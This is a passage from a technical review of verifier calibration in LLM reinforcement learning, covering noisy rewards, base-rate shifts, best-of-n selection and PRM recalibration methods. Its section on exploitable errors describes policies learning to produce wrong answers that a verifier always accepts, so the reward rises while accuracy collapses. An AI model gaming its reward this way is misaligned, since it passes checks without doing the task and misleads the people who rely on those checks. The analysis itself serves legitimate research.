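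In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) also notice the cancellation and avoid it by passing corrected values to the update without standardising them. One of their two methods uses r̂. The other needs only the false-negative rate, M. It weights an accepted response by M and a rejected one by M − 1, so the average weight is 0 for correct responses and −J for wrong ones.

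These weights equal r − (1 − M), the ordinary reward minus a constant. Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the expected policy gradient, so the second method has the same expected gradient as the uncorrected reward without normalisation. This fits Cai and colleagues' finding that accuracy hardly changed when they deliberately entered wrong values of M.

The two corrections nevertheless made a large difference in one test, where the false-negative rate was 5% for answers in some formats and 45% for answers in others. Training on the noisy rewards lowered the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on six sets of maths problems from 20.3% to 17.6%, although J was positive for every format. Training with the corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. Both corrections are linear functions of the same pass/fail reward, so they add no information about which responses were correct.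 The improvement must come from the different scaling of the updates, including the lack of standardisation.

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a correction using constant error rates can't remove all the bias if the verifier's errors depend on the response. The remaining bias depends on how the errors correlate with the policy's possible changes, as it does with calibrated scores.

### Errors that the policy can learn to exploit

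Random verifier errors are equally likely for all wrong responses, but a real verifier may accept wrong responses much more often when they have a particular feature. If the policy sometimes produces that feature, training can make it more common. Gupta and Joshi call such false positives exploitable and conclude that these errors explain most of the apparent conflict between studies that find noise harmless and studies that find it destructive.

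Suppose that 50% of a policy's responses are correct at the start of training, 49% are ordinary wrong responses and 1% are wrong responses with the feature. The verifier accepts 90% of the correct responses, 10% of the ordinary wrong ones and all of those with the feature. Its overall false-positive rate is 12% and J is 0.78, so it looks good. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives the following results.

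| β | Correct | Wrong, with the feature | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 1% | 0.51 |
| 1 | 68% | 2% | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 95% | 3% | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 95% | 5% | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 87% | 13% | 0.91 |
| 0.025 | 48% | 52% | 0.95 |

As the penalty weakens, accuracy first rises and then collapses, while the average reward rises throughout. At first, almost all the wrong responses are ordinary ones, and replacing them with correct responses raises both accuracy and reward. Once the ordinary wrong responses are gone, the reward can rise only by replacing correct responses, which the verifier accepts 90% of the time, with wrong ones that it always accepts. By then J is −0.1. The analysis by Rad and colleagues still gives the right direction of change at each moment, but the initial sign of J doesn't determine the outcome, because the verifier's error rates change with the policy.

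A KL penalty therefore lowers final accuracy when the verifier's errors are random, but can prevent a collapse when they are exploitable. Training for longer helps in the first case and hurts in the second.

If the verifier accepted responses with the feature only half the time, they would earn less than correct ones and training would eventually remove them. Gupta and Joshi report such a case from controlled arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, in which the policy didn't exploit an error that appeared only half the time. One exploitable error reduced accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for clean training, and another held it at 64.3%. The loss of accuracy followed the product of how much better than average the responses with the feature scored and how often the policy produced them at the start. Both can be measured before training, so they can be used to predict the loss,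 which explains much more than calling an error exploitable after a run has collapsed.

Similar failures occur with real verifiers. In studies that Gupta and Joshi summarise, five of ten training runs against one model-based judge collapsed. Using a PRM's score as the reward for whole solutions also cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K from 71% to 31%. When Plesner and colleagues replaced their unit tests with a 4-billion-parameter judge, the true reward peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's reward rose. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true reward peaked at 0.871. Plesner and colleagues trained once with each judge and don't identify what the policy learned to do.

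Many false positives are harmless, however. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which incomplete unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.2 points. The kind of error may matter too. Cai and colleagues compared a rule-based checker, which tends to reject correct answers in unusual forms, with a small language model as judge, which can accept wrong ones. All four policies they trained had higher average accuracy across six sets of maths problems when the checker provided the reward. For Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy was 12.6% before training, 15.9% after training with the checker and 8.7% after training with the judge.

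A verifier with low calibration error can still make errors that the policy learns to exploit. If the verifier gives a score of 1 to wrong responses that make up 1% of the total, those responses add at most 0.01 to its expected calibration error. That error is averaged over the policy's initial responses, and training can make the wrong responses much more common.

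## How calibration changes with difficulty, generator and selection

Developers usually measure a verifier's calibration on one set of answers and then use the verifier on another. The new problems may be harder, a different generator may write the answers, or the system may keep only the highest-scoring answer out of many. Any of these can change how often an answer scored 0.9 is correct, even though the verifier is the same.

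### The same score at a different base rate

Let p be the base rate, and let f₁(s) and f₀(s) be the probabilities that a correct and a wrong answer get the score s. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer with score s is correct are

P(correct | s) / P(wrong | s) = p/(1 − p) × f₁(s)/f₀(s).

The last factor, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more common the score is among correct answers than among wrong ones. If a score of 0.9 is calibrated at a base rate of 50%, the left side is 0.9/0.1 = 9 and p/(1 − p) is 1, so the likelihood ratio is 9. Where only 10% of answers are correct, the odds are 1/9 × 9 = 1, and an answer scored 0.9 is correct half the time. Where 90% are correct, the odds are 9 × 9 = 81, and such an answer is correct about 99% of the time.

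| Score, calibrated at 50% | Likelihood ratio | Chance correct at a 10% base rate | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.92 | 0.999 |

A change in base rate shifts every score by the same amount in log-odds. Going from 50% to 10% subtracts 2.20. The order of the scores stays the same, so best-of-n still picks the same answer, but a threshold calculated by weighing wrong acceptances against wrong rejections is no longer correct. An operator who should accept answers with at least an 80% chance of being correct needs a score of 0.97 at a 10% base rate and 0.31 at a 90% base rate.

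A change in the base rate, the share of answers that are correct, can cause calibration error without reducing discrimination. For example, a verifier that gives a score of 0.9 to 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and 0.1 to the rest, has an AUROC of 0.90 at any base rate. Its ECE is zero when half the answers are correct, but 0.144 when 10% or 90% are. Its scores are too high on average at the 10% base rate and too low at 90%.

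All this assumes that f₁ and f₀ stay fixed, so hard problems differ from easy ones only in having fewer correct answers. This assumption can fail without harming calibration. The two-value verifier from the first section gives every answer to a hard problem a low score, so its score distributions change with difficulty and it stays calibrated on both easy and hard problems. Other failures of the assumption can make calibration worse than the change in base rate alone would.

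### Process reward models on MATH500 and AIME

Park and colleagues compared a Qwen PRM's scores for partial solutions, before any recalibration, with the share of sampled continuations that reached the correct answer. ECE ranged from 0.10 to 0.28 on MATH500 and from 0.24 to 0.51 on the much harder AIME problems. On AIME, overestimates made up at least 96% of the squared error for every generator.

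The base rate could explain much of this. R1-Qwen-7B solves 76% of MATH500 and 14% of AIME in one attempt. A score that correctly indicates a 90% chance of success on MATH500 would indicate a 32% chance on AIME if its likelihood ratio were the same on both.

Park and colleagues also conclude that weaker generators make the overestimation worse. The table lists their six generators from weakest to strongest on MATH500. The metric in the last column weights every bin of scores equally, unlike ECE.

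| Generator | MATH500 solved | MATH500 ECE | AIME solved | AIME ECE | AIME, bins weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 0.28 | 0.4% | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 0.24 | 2.7% | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 0.13 | 7.8% | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 0.16 | 9.3% | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 0.11 | 14.1% | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 0.10 | 8.9% | 0.35 | 0.39 |

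The claim holds on MATH500, where the rank correlation between a generator's success rate and its ECE is −0.94 and the two weightings give identical figures. On AIME the correlation is +0.83 by ECE, and the strongest generator has the largest error. With equal weights, the AIME correlation is −0.60. Llama-3.2-1B has a lower ECE on AIME than on MATH500, although it solves almost no AIME problems.

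Since nearly all the errors on AIME are overestimates, ECE is roughly the average score minus the average success rate. The average score is therefore near 0.24 for Llama-3.2-1B and near 0.65 for R1-Qwen-7B. Apparently the PRM gave low scores to most of the weakest model's partial solutions, which were bad, and much more often gave high scores to bad ones from the strongest model.

Weighting bins equally hides this, because it counts the few partial solutions with high scores as heavily as the many with low ones. If a generator never succeeds, the gap in each bin is the bin's average score. With evenly spaced bins, the equally weighted error would then be about 0.5 for any verifier that uses the whole scale. The 0.49 for Llama-3.2-1B may therefore reflect little more than its near-zero success rate. ECE better measures the error on a typical partial solution, and on AIME it was no higher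 for weaker generators.

### Why correct answers to hard problems get rejected

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, varied difficulty, generator and verifier separately. They used GPT-4o and fourteen open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and each model served as both generator and verifier. The test set had 2,347 problems in maths, 1,196 in general knowledge and 901 in reasoning about short texts, logic and science. Every generator answered each problem 64 times. They defined a problem's difficulty as the average success rate across generators.

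Zhou and colleagues gave a verifier a problem and one answer, but not the reference answer. The verifier wrote out its reasoning and ended with a verdict of correct or incorrect. For each problem and generator, they kept eight answers for judging, four correct and four wrong where possible. They reported the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, neither of which depends directly on the base rate.

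They first divided the problems into four equal groups by difficulty. Verifiers accepted a steadily larger share of correct answers as the problems got easier, in every subject and model family. The share of wrong answers they rejected showed no clear trend. Gupta and Joshi, citing the conference version of the study, report that verifiers wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest group and 0.6% in the easiest. The text of the first version describes the trend but doesn't give these two numbers.

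A likely reason is that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the problem asks for the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. Bob chooses among six balls, and the bags match if he picks either of the two that share a colour, so the answer is 1/3. A small Qwen model got this right. GPT-4o, as the verifier, counted two favourable outcomes out of six but gave the answer as 1/5 and rejected the solution. Such examples don't establish how often verifiers reject correct solutions for this reason.

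These figures imply that a rejection is weak evidence on hard problems. Suppose that verifiers accept 30% of wrong answers at every level of difficulty, and that half the answers are correct. A rejection then lowers an answer's chance of being correct from 50% to 41% in the hardest group and to under 1% in the easiest. An acceptance raises it to 63% in the hardest group and 77% in the easiest. On real hard problems, fewer answers are correct to begin with, so the chance is lower after either verdict.

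### Stronger generators make less visible mistakes

To compare generators fairly, Zhou and colleagues measured acceptance of correct answers only on problems that every generator had answered correctly at least once, and rejection of wrong answers only on problems that every generator had answered wrongly at least once. They drew one such answer per generator and problem, and averaged over eight draws. Most verifiers accepted over 70% of correct answers from any generator, and somewhat more from stronger ones. The rejection rate for wrong answers varied far more between generators. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B.

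Gupta and Joshi quote this fall from 0.68 to 0.17 as a general effect of stronger generators. The two numbers come from one verifier, two generators and one subject, but nearly all the verifiers showed the same tendency in all three subjects.

Another example suggests why. Two people each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both pick 2 or both pick an odd prime, which covers 26 of the 36 outcomes, so the answer is 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B identified these cases correctly but also counted the outcomes with an odd sum, and concluded that the probability was 1. The verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, identified the contradiction and worked out 13/18 itself. GPT-4o omitted the case in which both pick 2, but the rest of its solution was consistent with that mistake. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this solution, although it had reached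 the correct answer when checking Llama's.

Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B, which contradicts the assumption that score distributions stay fixed when the generator changes. A verdict is a score with two values, and the likelihood ratio of an acceptance is the share of correct answers accepted divided by the share of wrong answers accepted. Even if Qwen2.5-72B accepted every correct answer, an acceptance would multiply the odds that an answer is correct by only 1/0.32 = 3.1 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1/0.83 = 1.2 for Qwen3-32B.

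A stronger generator therefore changes calibration in opposite ways. More of its answers are correct, which makes the old scores too low, but its wrong answers are harder to detect, which makes the scores too high. Suppose the weaker generator is right 50% of the time and the stronger one 80%. Someone who corrected for the base rate but kept the likelihood ratio of 3.1 would give an accepted answer from the stronger generator a 93% chance of being correct, when the true figure would be at most 83%.

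The experiments can't establish how well calibrated a numerical score would have been, because a verifier that accepts a convincing wrong answer gives the same verdict whether its confidence is 0.55 or 0.95. The verifier could remain calibrated if its confidence fell as its verdicts became less reliable. But if the share of correct or wrong answers scoring above a fixed cutoff changes, the score distribution for at least one of those groups must have changed.

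### Stronger verifiers help mainly on medium problems

Zhou and colleagues found that, averaged over all problems, a verifier's accuracy rose almost in proportion to its own success at solving them. Accuracy here is the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so guessing gives 50%. The relation was different when they separated the problems by difficulty.

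- On problems that generators solved 40–50% of the time, the relation was close to a straight line, with a correlation above 0.9.
- On hard maths problems, solved 10–30% of the time, accuracy levelled off at around 65%, and better problem-solvers were barely better verifiers.
- On easy problems, solved 80–90% of the time, verifiers with own success rates above about 90% differed widely in accuracy.

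On hard reasoning problems, verifier accuracy fell below 50%. This can happen when a verifier solves the problem itself and compares answers, if the question has few options. If there are three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one, it rejects every correct answer and accepts any wrong answer that matches its own. If wrong answers are split evenly between the two wrong options, it rejects half of them, so its accuracy is 25%.

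The same patterns determined how much a verifier improved the final answers. On fairly easy maths problems, keeping only answers that GPT-4o accepted reduced the gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B from 10.3 to 2.5 percentage points, because the weaker model's mistakes were easier to filter out. With a strong generator, Qwen2.5-72B, verification gained no more than about 10 points at any difficulty. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter verifier with GPT-4o made little difference with this generator.

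All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and most wrote only short reasoning before the verdict. Two Qwen3 models that reasoned at greater length also accepted more correct answers on easier problems and rejected fewer wrong ones from stronger generators. Unlike the others, they were better at rejecting wrong answers on easier problems. Longer reasoning might weaken some of the effects, but the evidence for this comes from only two models in one family.

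### Models that judge their own answers

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that language models are often less accurate at verifying answers than at solving the same tasks. The gap appeared across model families and in multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems.

When answers are easy to compare, which excludes most programs, a model can verify a proposed answer by solving the problem again and accepting the answer exactly when the two agree. Let r be the probability that the new attempt is correct. The model then accepts a correct answer with probability r. It rejects a wrong answer whenever the new attempt is correct, and sometimes when the new attempt is wrong in a different way, so with probability at least r. Its verdicts are therefore right at least as often as its solutions, whichever model wrote the answers. A model that verifies less accurately than it solves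 would do better to solve the problem itself before looking at the proposed answer.

Checking an answer by solving the problem again still gives badly calibrated verdicts, because the chance that an accepted answer is correct depends on the generator's accuracy, which can't be read from the verdict. For example, the generator that counts multiples of 3 or 5 gets either 47, which is correct, or 53. If it gets 47 in 70% of attempts and checks each answer with one new attempt, 84% of the answers it accepts are correct. If it gets 47 in only 30% of attempts, acceptance lowers the probability that an answer is correct from 30% to 16%.

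A verifier from another family should share fewer of these mistakes, though the error correlations Liu measured suggest the improvement may be modest. Zhou and colleagues also cite several earlier studies in which models favoured their own outputs, a bias that a fresh attempt at the problem would avoid.

### Moving a threshold to another benchmark

Balaji tested certified thresholds, which are meant to keep the error rate among accepted answers below a target, on new kinds of problems. He took both the thresholds and the classifiers that scored the answers from GSM8K, and applied them unchanged to the same generators' answers to science questions, common-sense questions and logic puzzles. The target for each generator was its overall error rate on GSM8K.

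Across 72 combinations of generator, benchmark and score type, the error rate among accepted answers exceeded the target in 40, by up to 28 percentage points. All 40 were among the 45 combinations in which the generator's error rate on the new benchmark was above the target.

Balaji divided the results by difficulty only after collecting the data, and results from the same generator aren't independent. The split is also less surprising because the threshold barely reduced error. On the new benchmark, the median error among accepted answers was 0.94 times the error among all answers. A threshold with so little effect will miss the target whenever the new problems are noticeably harder and meet it whenever they are easier.

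A change in the base rate alone would probably not have made the thresholds this ineffective. Suppose a generator gets 16% of its GSM8K answers wrong, and the threshold reduces the error rate among accepted answers to 11.2%, or 0.7 times the overall rate. On a benchmark where 40% of answers are wrong, with the same score distributions for correct and wrong answers, Bayes' rule gives an error rate of 31% among accepted answers, or 0.77 times the overall rate. A median of 0.94 suggests that the scores also became worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones, which correcting them for a new base rate would not fix.

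### The highest of n scores

Selection can undermine calibration even if the problems, generator and verifier stay the same. The verifier in the earlier example gives 0.9 to 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and 0.1 to the rest. Half the problems are easy, with 90% of answers correct, and half are hard, with 10% correct. The verifier is calibrated on the two kinds of problem together. The table shows what happens when the system draws n answers and keeps one with the highest score.

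| Answers drawn | Accuracy of the kept answer | Kept answers scored 0.9 | Share of those that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 57% | 65% | 86% |
| 4 | 63% | 77% | 82% |
| 16 | 73% | 98% | 75% |
| Limit | 74% | 100% | 74% |

Selection improves the answers, but their scores rise faster than their accuracy. With a single draw, a score of 0.9 is partly evidence that the problem is easy, because 82% of answers to easy problems get that score and only 18% of answers to hard ones do. With 16 draws, almost every hard problem also produces at least one answer scored 0.9, so the score no longer indicates whether the problem is easy.

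When a verifier is calibrated only on average across problems, the highest score among several sampled answers overstates the chance that the answer is correct. A verifier calibrated on each problem separately would not have this defect. If the samples are independent once the problem is fixed, the other answers' scores carry no information about whether the winning answer is correct, so an answer that wins with a score of 0.9 would still be correct 90% of the time. Developers normally measure only average calibration.

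Averaging over scores can hide miscalibration, just as averaging over problems can. Suppose that a verifier overstates the chance of success by 0.3 for the top 3% of its scores and is perfectly calibrated elsewhere. Its ECE is only 0.009. But if answers with these top scores are equally common on every problem, the highest-scoring of 32 answers will have an overstated score 62% of the time.

### Certified thresholds after best-of-n

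Balaji measured this effect for two generators on GSM8K problems that were not used to train the classifiers. Balaji set the thresholds using single, unselected answers to half of the problems, then applied them to the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers to each of the other problems. The table gives the error among accepted answers divided by the target, so a figure above 1 means that the error exceeded the target.

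| Generator and score | Single answers | Best of 32 | How often the procedure certified a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, internal activations | 0.87 | 1.52 | 5% |
| Qwen3-4B, token probabilities | 0.78 | 1.12 | 9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, token probabilities | 0.92 | 1.25 | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, internal activations | 0.70 | 0.69 | 14% |

In the first row, about 15% of the accepted answers were wrong, against a target of 10%. The usual check on a certificate would have missed this because it counts every draw of the calibration set, including those in which the procedure accepted nothing. By that count, the measured error exceeded the target in at most 5.6% of draws, within the permitted 10%. The samples are small because the procedure certified a threshold in so few draws.

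The exception in the last row is the score that worked best for selecting answers. Selecting by it raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy by 7.7 points, and the gain grew with every increase in n. For Qwen3-4B, accuracy with the activation score peaked at two answers and then fell by 3.3 points. Selecting by a good enough score lowers the error rate among answers that reach the threshold, which can offset the inflation of their scores.

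Setting the threshold on best-of-n answers restores the guarantee, because the calibration answers then go through the same selection as the new ones. But at 32 answers, average coverage was 0.5% or less in three of the four cases. It rose only with the activation score on Qwen3.5-4B, from 9% to 22%.

### A policy that changes during training

As the policy's success rate rises during reinforcement learning, the base-rate effect makes a fixed verifier's scores too low. This alone does little harm to a pass/fail reward, because the threshold that maximises the signal factor J depends only on the two score distributions. For a verifier calibrated at a 50% base rate, that threshold remains 0.5 as long as the distributions don't change.

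Like best-of-n, training favours high-scoring responses. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(s/β), where s is the response's score and β is the weight of the penalty, and by a constant for the problem. Responses with the same score get the same factor, so the share of them that are correct doesn't change. If the verifier was calibrated on that problem before training, it would still be calibrated for this ideal policy.

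A real policy can't adjust each response separately. In the earlier example of a verifier that scores only the writing, the ideal policy would produce more of the existing well-written responses, 80% of which are correct. Training may instead teach the policy to write its wrong answers well. The share of correct responses among those scored 0.8 would then fall, even though the problems and the verifier haven't changed.

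Several studies that Gupta and Joshi summarise found verifiers becoming less accurate during training. A frozen PRM lost accuracy as the policy learned. When a weak judge graded medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65%. In another study, 43% of the reward gained by training against a PRM disappeared when the researchers rephrased the responses, which means much of the gain had come from wording.

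The decline can be fast when a policy supplies its own labels. Some methods reward each response for agreeing with the policy's majority answer. Early in one such run, only 37% of the majority answers were correct but 92% of the rewards were, because most wrong responses also differed from the wrong majority answer and so correctly went unrewarded. This happens less often as the policy's responses become more alike. In another run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising.

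Drift doesn't always occur. A strong judge of the medical answers showed no such trend, and false positives from one set of incomplete unit tests didn't increase over 800 training steps. Updating the verifier along with the policy doesn't always prevent drift. When the reward was the policy's own certainty, a fixed scorer failed near step 100 while an updated one lasted through a 150-step run, but updated scorers collapsed in other, longer runs.

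For verifiers that compare responses with a reference answer, Gupta and Joshi regard drift as a hypothesis. Its main support is the study by Zhou and colleagues, but the verifiers in that study had no reference answers, and the generators were different models rather than successive stages of one policy. Testing the hypothesis would require labels for the policy's own responses at several points in training. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a verifier's error rates at least at the start and end of training.

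## Recalibrating a verifier before use

Recalibration uses labelled answers to adjust a verifier's scores until they match the observed frequency of correct answers. The methods that need the least compute only replace each score with another number. Others retrain part of the verifier, which takes more compute but can use information about the problem that a single score leaves out.

### The procedure

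1. Decide what the score is for and which event it should predict. The event might be that a finished answer is correct, or that a particular generator will get from a partial solution to a correct answer. If the system keeps the best of 32 answers, the event is that the kept answer is correct.
2. Collect answers from the generator and the kind of problems that the system will serve, using the same prompt and sampling settings, and label them.
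3. Split the labelled answers into a fitting set and a test set by problem, so that all the answers to one problem end up in the same set.
4. Fit the adjustment on the fitting set.
5. Measure calibration and discrimination on the test set, separately for easy and hard problems, for each subject and for each generator.
6. Decide in advance what will trigger a new fit.

Splitting by problem matters because a generator can produce the same answer to a problem more than once. If the same wrong answer appears in both sets, a retrained verifier can do well on the test by memorizing it. Answers to the same problem also carry less information than answers to different problems. If the labels of any two have a correlation of ρ, then m answers are worth m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones for estimating how often answers are correct. With ρ = 0.5, a thousand labels spread evenly over 100 problems are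 worth only about 182 labels on different problems.

An operator should recheck calibration whenever the generator, prompt or verifier version changes. If only the base rate has changed, shifting all the log-odds by a constant may be enough, but confirming this requires fresh labels. To detect slower drift, the operator could label 100 new answers a month. If their recalibrated scores average 0.9, about 90 should be correct, and if the scores are still calibrated, fewer than 84 would be correct only about 2% of the time.

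### Three fits to the same 100 answers

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every score by the same number, T, chosen so that the scores best fit the labels. A T above 1 moves scores towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves them away from it.

Isotonic regression starts with the share of correct answers at each score. Wherever a score has a lower share than the score below it, the method merges the two groups of answers and gives both scores the combined share. It repeats this until the shares never fall as the score rises.

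Histogram binning divides the scale into bins of equal width and replaces each score with the share of correct answers in its bin.

The table shows the results of applying all three methods to 100 labelled answers, 20 at each of five scores. The temperature that minimises log loss is 2.0, and the histogram has ten bins.

| Raw score | Correct, out of 20 | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression | Histogram binning |
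|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 9 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | 14 | 0.63 | 0.675 | 0.70 |
| 0.85 | 13 | 0.70 | 0.675 | 0.65 |
| 0.92 | 15 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.825 |
| 0.98 | 18 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.825 |

Temperature scaling is strictly increasing, so it doesn't change the order of the answers. Isotonic regression gives answers scored 0.75 and 0.85 the same new score, so best-of-n would have to break a new tie. Histogram binning ties 0.92 with 0.98, although the answers scored 0.98 were right more often. It also reverses the order of 0.75 and 0.85 because of a single answer out of 20.

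Isotonic regression and histogram binning always have zero calibration error on the data they were fitted to, because each new score is the share of correct answers in its group. This would be true even if the labels were random, so only the error on the test set shows whether the fit is good.

Temperature scaling can't move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other. If a verifier gives 0.65 to partial solutions that succeed 14% of the time, no temperature will bring that score below 0.5. Platt scaling can lower it below 0.5 because it adds a fitted constant to the log-odds as well as rescaling them.

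### Opposite errors on easy and hard problems

Suppose answers scored 0.7 are right 90% of the time on easy problems and 30% of the time on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. A map from old scores to new ones has to give all these answers the same new score. The best choice is 0.6, which is calibrated on average but 0.3 too low on the easy problems and 0.3 too high on the hard ones. More labels won't help, because they only make the estimate of the average more precise. If the next batch of problems is all hard, these scores will all be 0.3 too high.

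The main limitation of the three standard methods is that answers with equal scores still have equal scores after recalibration. Correcting the errors above therefore requires a second input that differs between easy and hard answers. An operator can fit a separate map for each subject or generator, since the system can identify these, but it usually can't identify how hard a problem is. Park and colleagues describe the limitation differently, saying that the three methods shift or rescale all scores uniformly and so work only if the verifier errs in the same direction everywhere. This isn't quite right for isotonic regression and histogram binning, which in the table raise the lowest score and reduce the others.

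### Retraining a PRM on measured success rates

Park and colleagues propose an alternative that takes its second input from the PRM's internal activations, which carry information about the problem and the current step. For each of their six generators, they sampled eight solutions to each of 500 questions from the MATH training set. They then sampled eight continuations from every partial solution and used the share that ended correctly as its label.

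They then replaced the PRM's output layer with one that predicts three quantiles of the success rate: 10%, 50% and 90%. Training also changed small adapters in every fourth layer of the network. The new outputs start out equal to the PRM's original score, and training adjusts them with a quantile loss. For a predicted quantile r at level β and a measured success rate p̃, the loss is

β × max(0, p̃ − r) + (1 − β) × max(0, r − p̃).

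At β = 0.1, the loss for predicting too high is nine times the loss for predicting too low by the same amount. Raising r slightly adds (1 − β) per unit to the loss for each label below r and subtracts β per unit for each label above it. These changes cancel when a fraction β of the labels lies below r, so r is the β-quantile.

Labels based on only eight continuations are noisy, which makes the low quantile too cautious. If every partial solution of some kind succeeds half the time, the true 10% quantile is 0.5. But the measured shares vary by chance, and their 10% quantile is 0.25. A system aiming for a 99% chance of at least one correct answer would then draw 17 samples when 7 are enough. Park and colleagues note that more continuations would reduce the noise.

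The table gives ECE before and after retraining, using the predicted median as the score. The last column again weights every bin equally.

| Generator | MATH500 | AIME | AIME, bins weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.24 → 0.004 | 0.49 → 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 → 0.15 | 0.28 → 0.08 | 0.46 → 0.40 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.13 → 0.09 | 0.48 → 0.08 | 0.36 → 0.16 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.16 → 0.14 | 0.40 → 0.09 | 0.39 → 0.29 |
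| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.11 → 0.09 | 0.51 → 0.07 | 0.37 → 0.13 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.10 → 0.09 | 0.35 → 0.10 | 0.39 → 0.28 |

The improvement on MATH500 is modest for the Qwen-2.5 generators, whose scores needed little correction. The improvement on AIME is large for every generator, even though the fitting data contained no AIME problems.

The same paper compares the method with temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning. These simple methods often helped with weak generators such as Llama-3.2-1B, where most scores were too high, but they did poorly on AIME. That is unsurprising, since they were fitted on MATH problems, which are much easier. Retraining did better with all three PRMs tested. The Qwen PRM was badly calibrated at first but ended up better calibrated than the other two, so poor initial calibration isn't a good reason to reject a verifier.

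### Would a low constant score as well?

A verifier that returns the same low number for every partial solution would also have a small calibration error on AIME. If it always returned 0, its ECE would equal the average success rate. Llama-3.2-1B solves 0.42% of AIME problems in one attempt, so the verifier's ECE would be about 0.004, the same as the retrained PRM's. For R1-Qwen-7B, which solves 14%, always returning 0.07 would give an ECE of about 0.07, as in the table.

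Park and colleagues acknowledge that binned measures can reward this kind of collapse. If a verifier always gave the same score, all its scores would fall into one bin, and weighting the bins equally would not change the error. For R1-Qwen-7B, equal weighting raises the error from 0.07 to 0.13, so the scores are not all the same. But the same comparison shows that the rarer scores are much less reliable than the common ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, the error is 0.08 by ECE and 0.40 with equal weights.

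The Brier score could help detect a nearly constant verifier. A verifier that always predicts the average success rate has a Brier score equal to the variance of the success rates, and a useful verifier should score lower. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, the retrained PRM's Brier score is 0.069. The paper doesn't report the variance, which could be anything up to 0.12 given the average success rate of 14%, so it's unclear whether the PRM does better than a constant prediction.

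The adaptive sampling results are better evidence on MATH500 than on AIME that the recalibrated scores distinguish harder problems from easier ones. On MATH500, the system drew more answers to harder problems, which it couldn't have done with a constant score. On AIME, it drew close to the maximum number of answers for almost every problem, as it would have done with a low constant score. Final accuracy doesn't settle this, because the adaptive best-of-n system used the original scores to choose among the answers.

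Anyone recalibrating a verifier can guard against this by comparing it with a baseline that always predicts the base rate of the fitting data, and by reporting AUROC and within-problem discrimination after recalibration. If the new scores beat the baseline only on ECE, or not at all, recalibration has mostly fitted the scores to the benchmark's overall difficulty.

Ma and colleagues address two other weaknesses of the quantile method. It predicts only the levels chosen before training, and because it fits each level separately, a higher quantile can come out below a lower one. Their replacement learns a single curve from the PRM's activations that never falls as the level rises, and it can supply any quantile without retraining. It is based on optimal transport, the mathematical theory of the most efficient way to turn one probability distribution into another. Sorting the original method's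 predicted quantiles would also stop them from crossing. Ma and colleagues report substantially better calibration than quantile regression for PRMs that already rank answers reliably. But their version of quantile regression predicts 11 levels with a single linear layer on fixed activations. Park and colleagues also trained adapters, so the comparison may understate what the original method can do.

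### PRMs that report how reliable a score is

A label of 12 successes in 16 continuations doesn't prove that the success rate is 0.75. Another 16 could easily give 10 or 14. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, train a PRM called BetaPRM on the counts themselves. For each partial solution it outputs a beta distribution over the success rate, described by a mean μ and a concentration κ, and training maximises the probability of the observed count under that distribution. The standard deviation is

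σ = √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)).

Two partial solutions can both have a mean of 0.8, but the standard deviation is 0.20 when the concentration κ is 3 and 0.05 when κ is 63. A second term in the loss penalises high concentration when the mean is far from the observed share.

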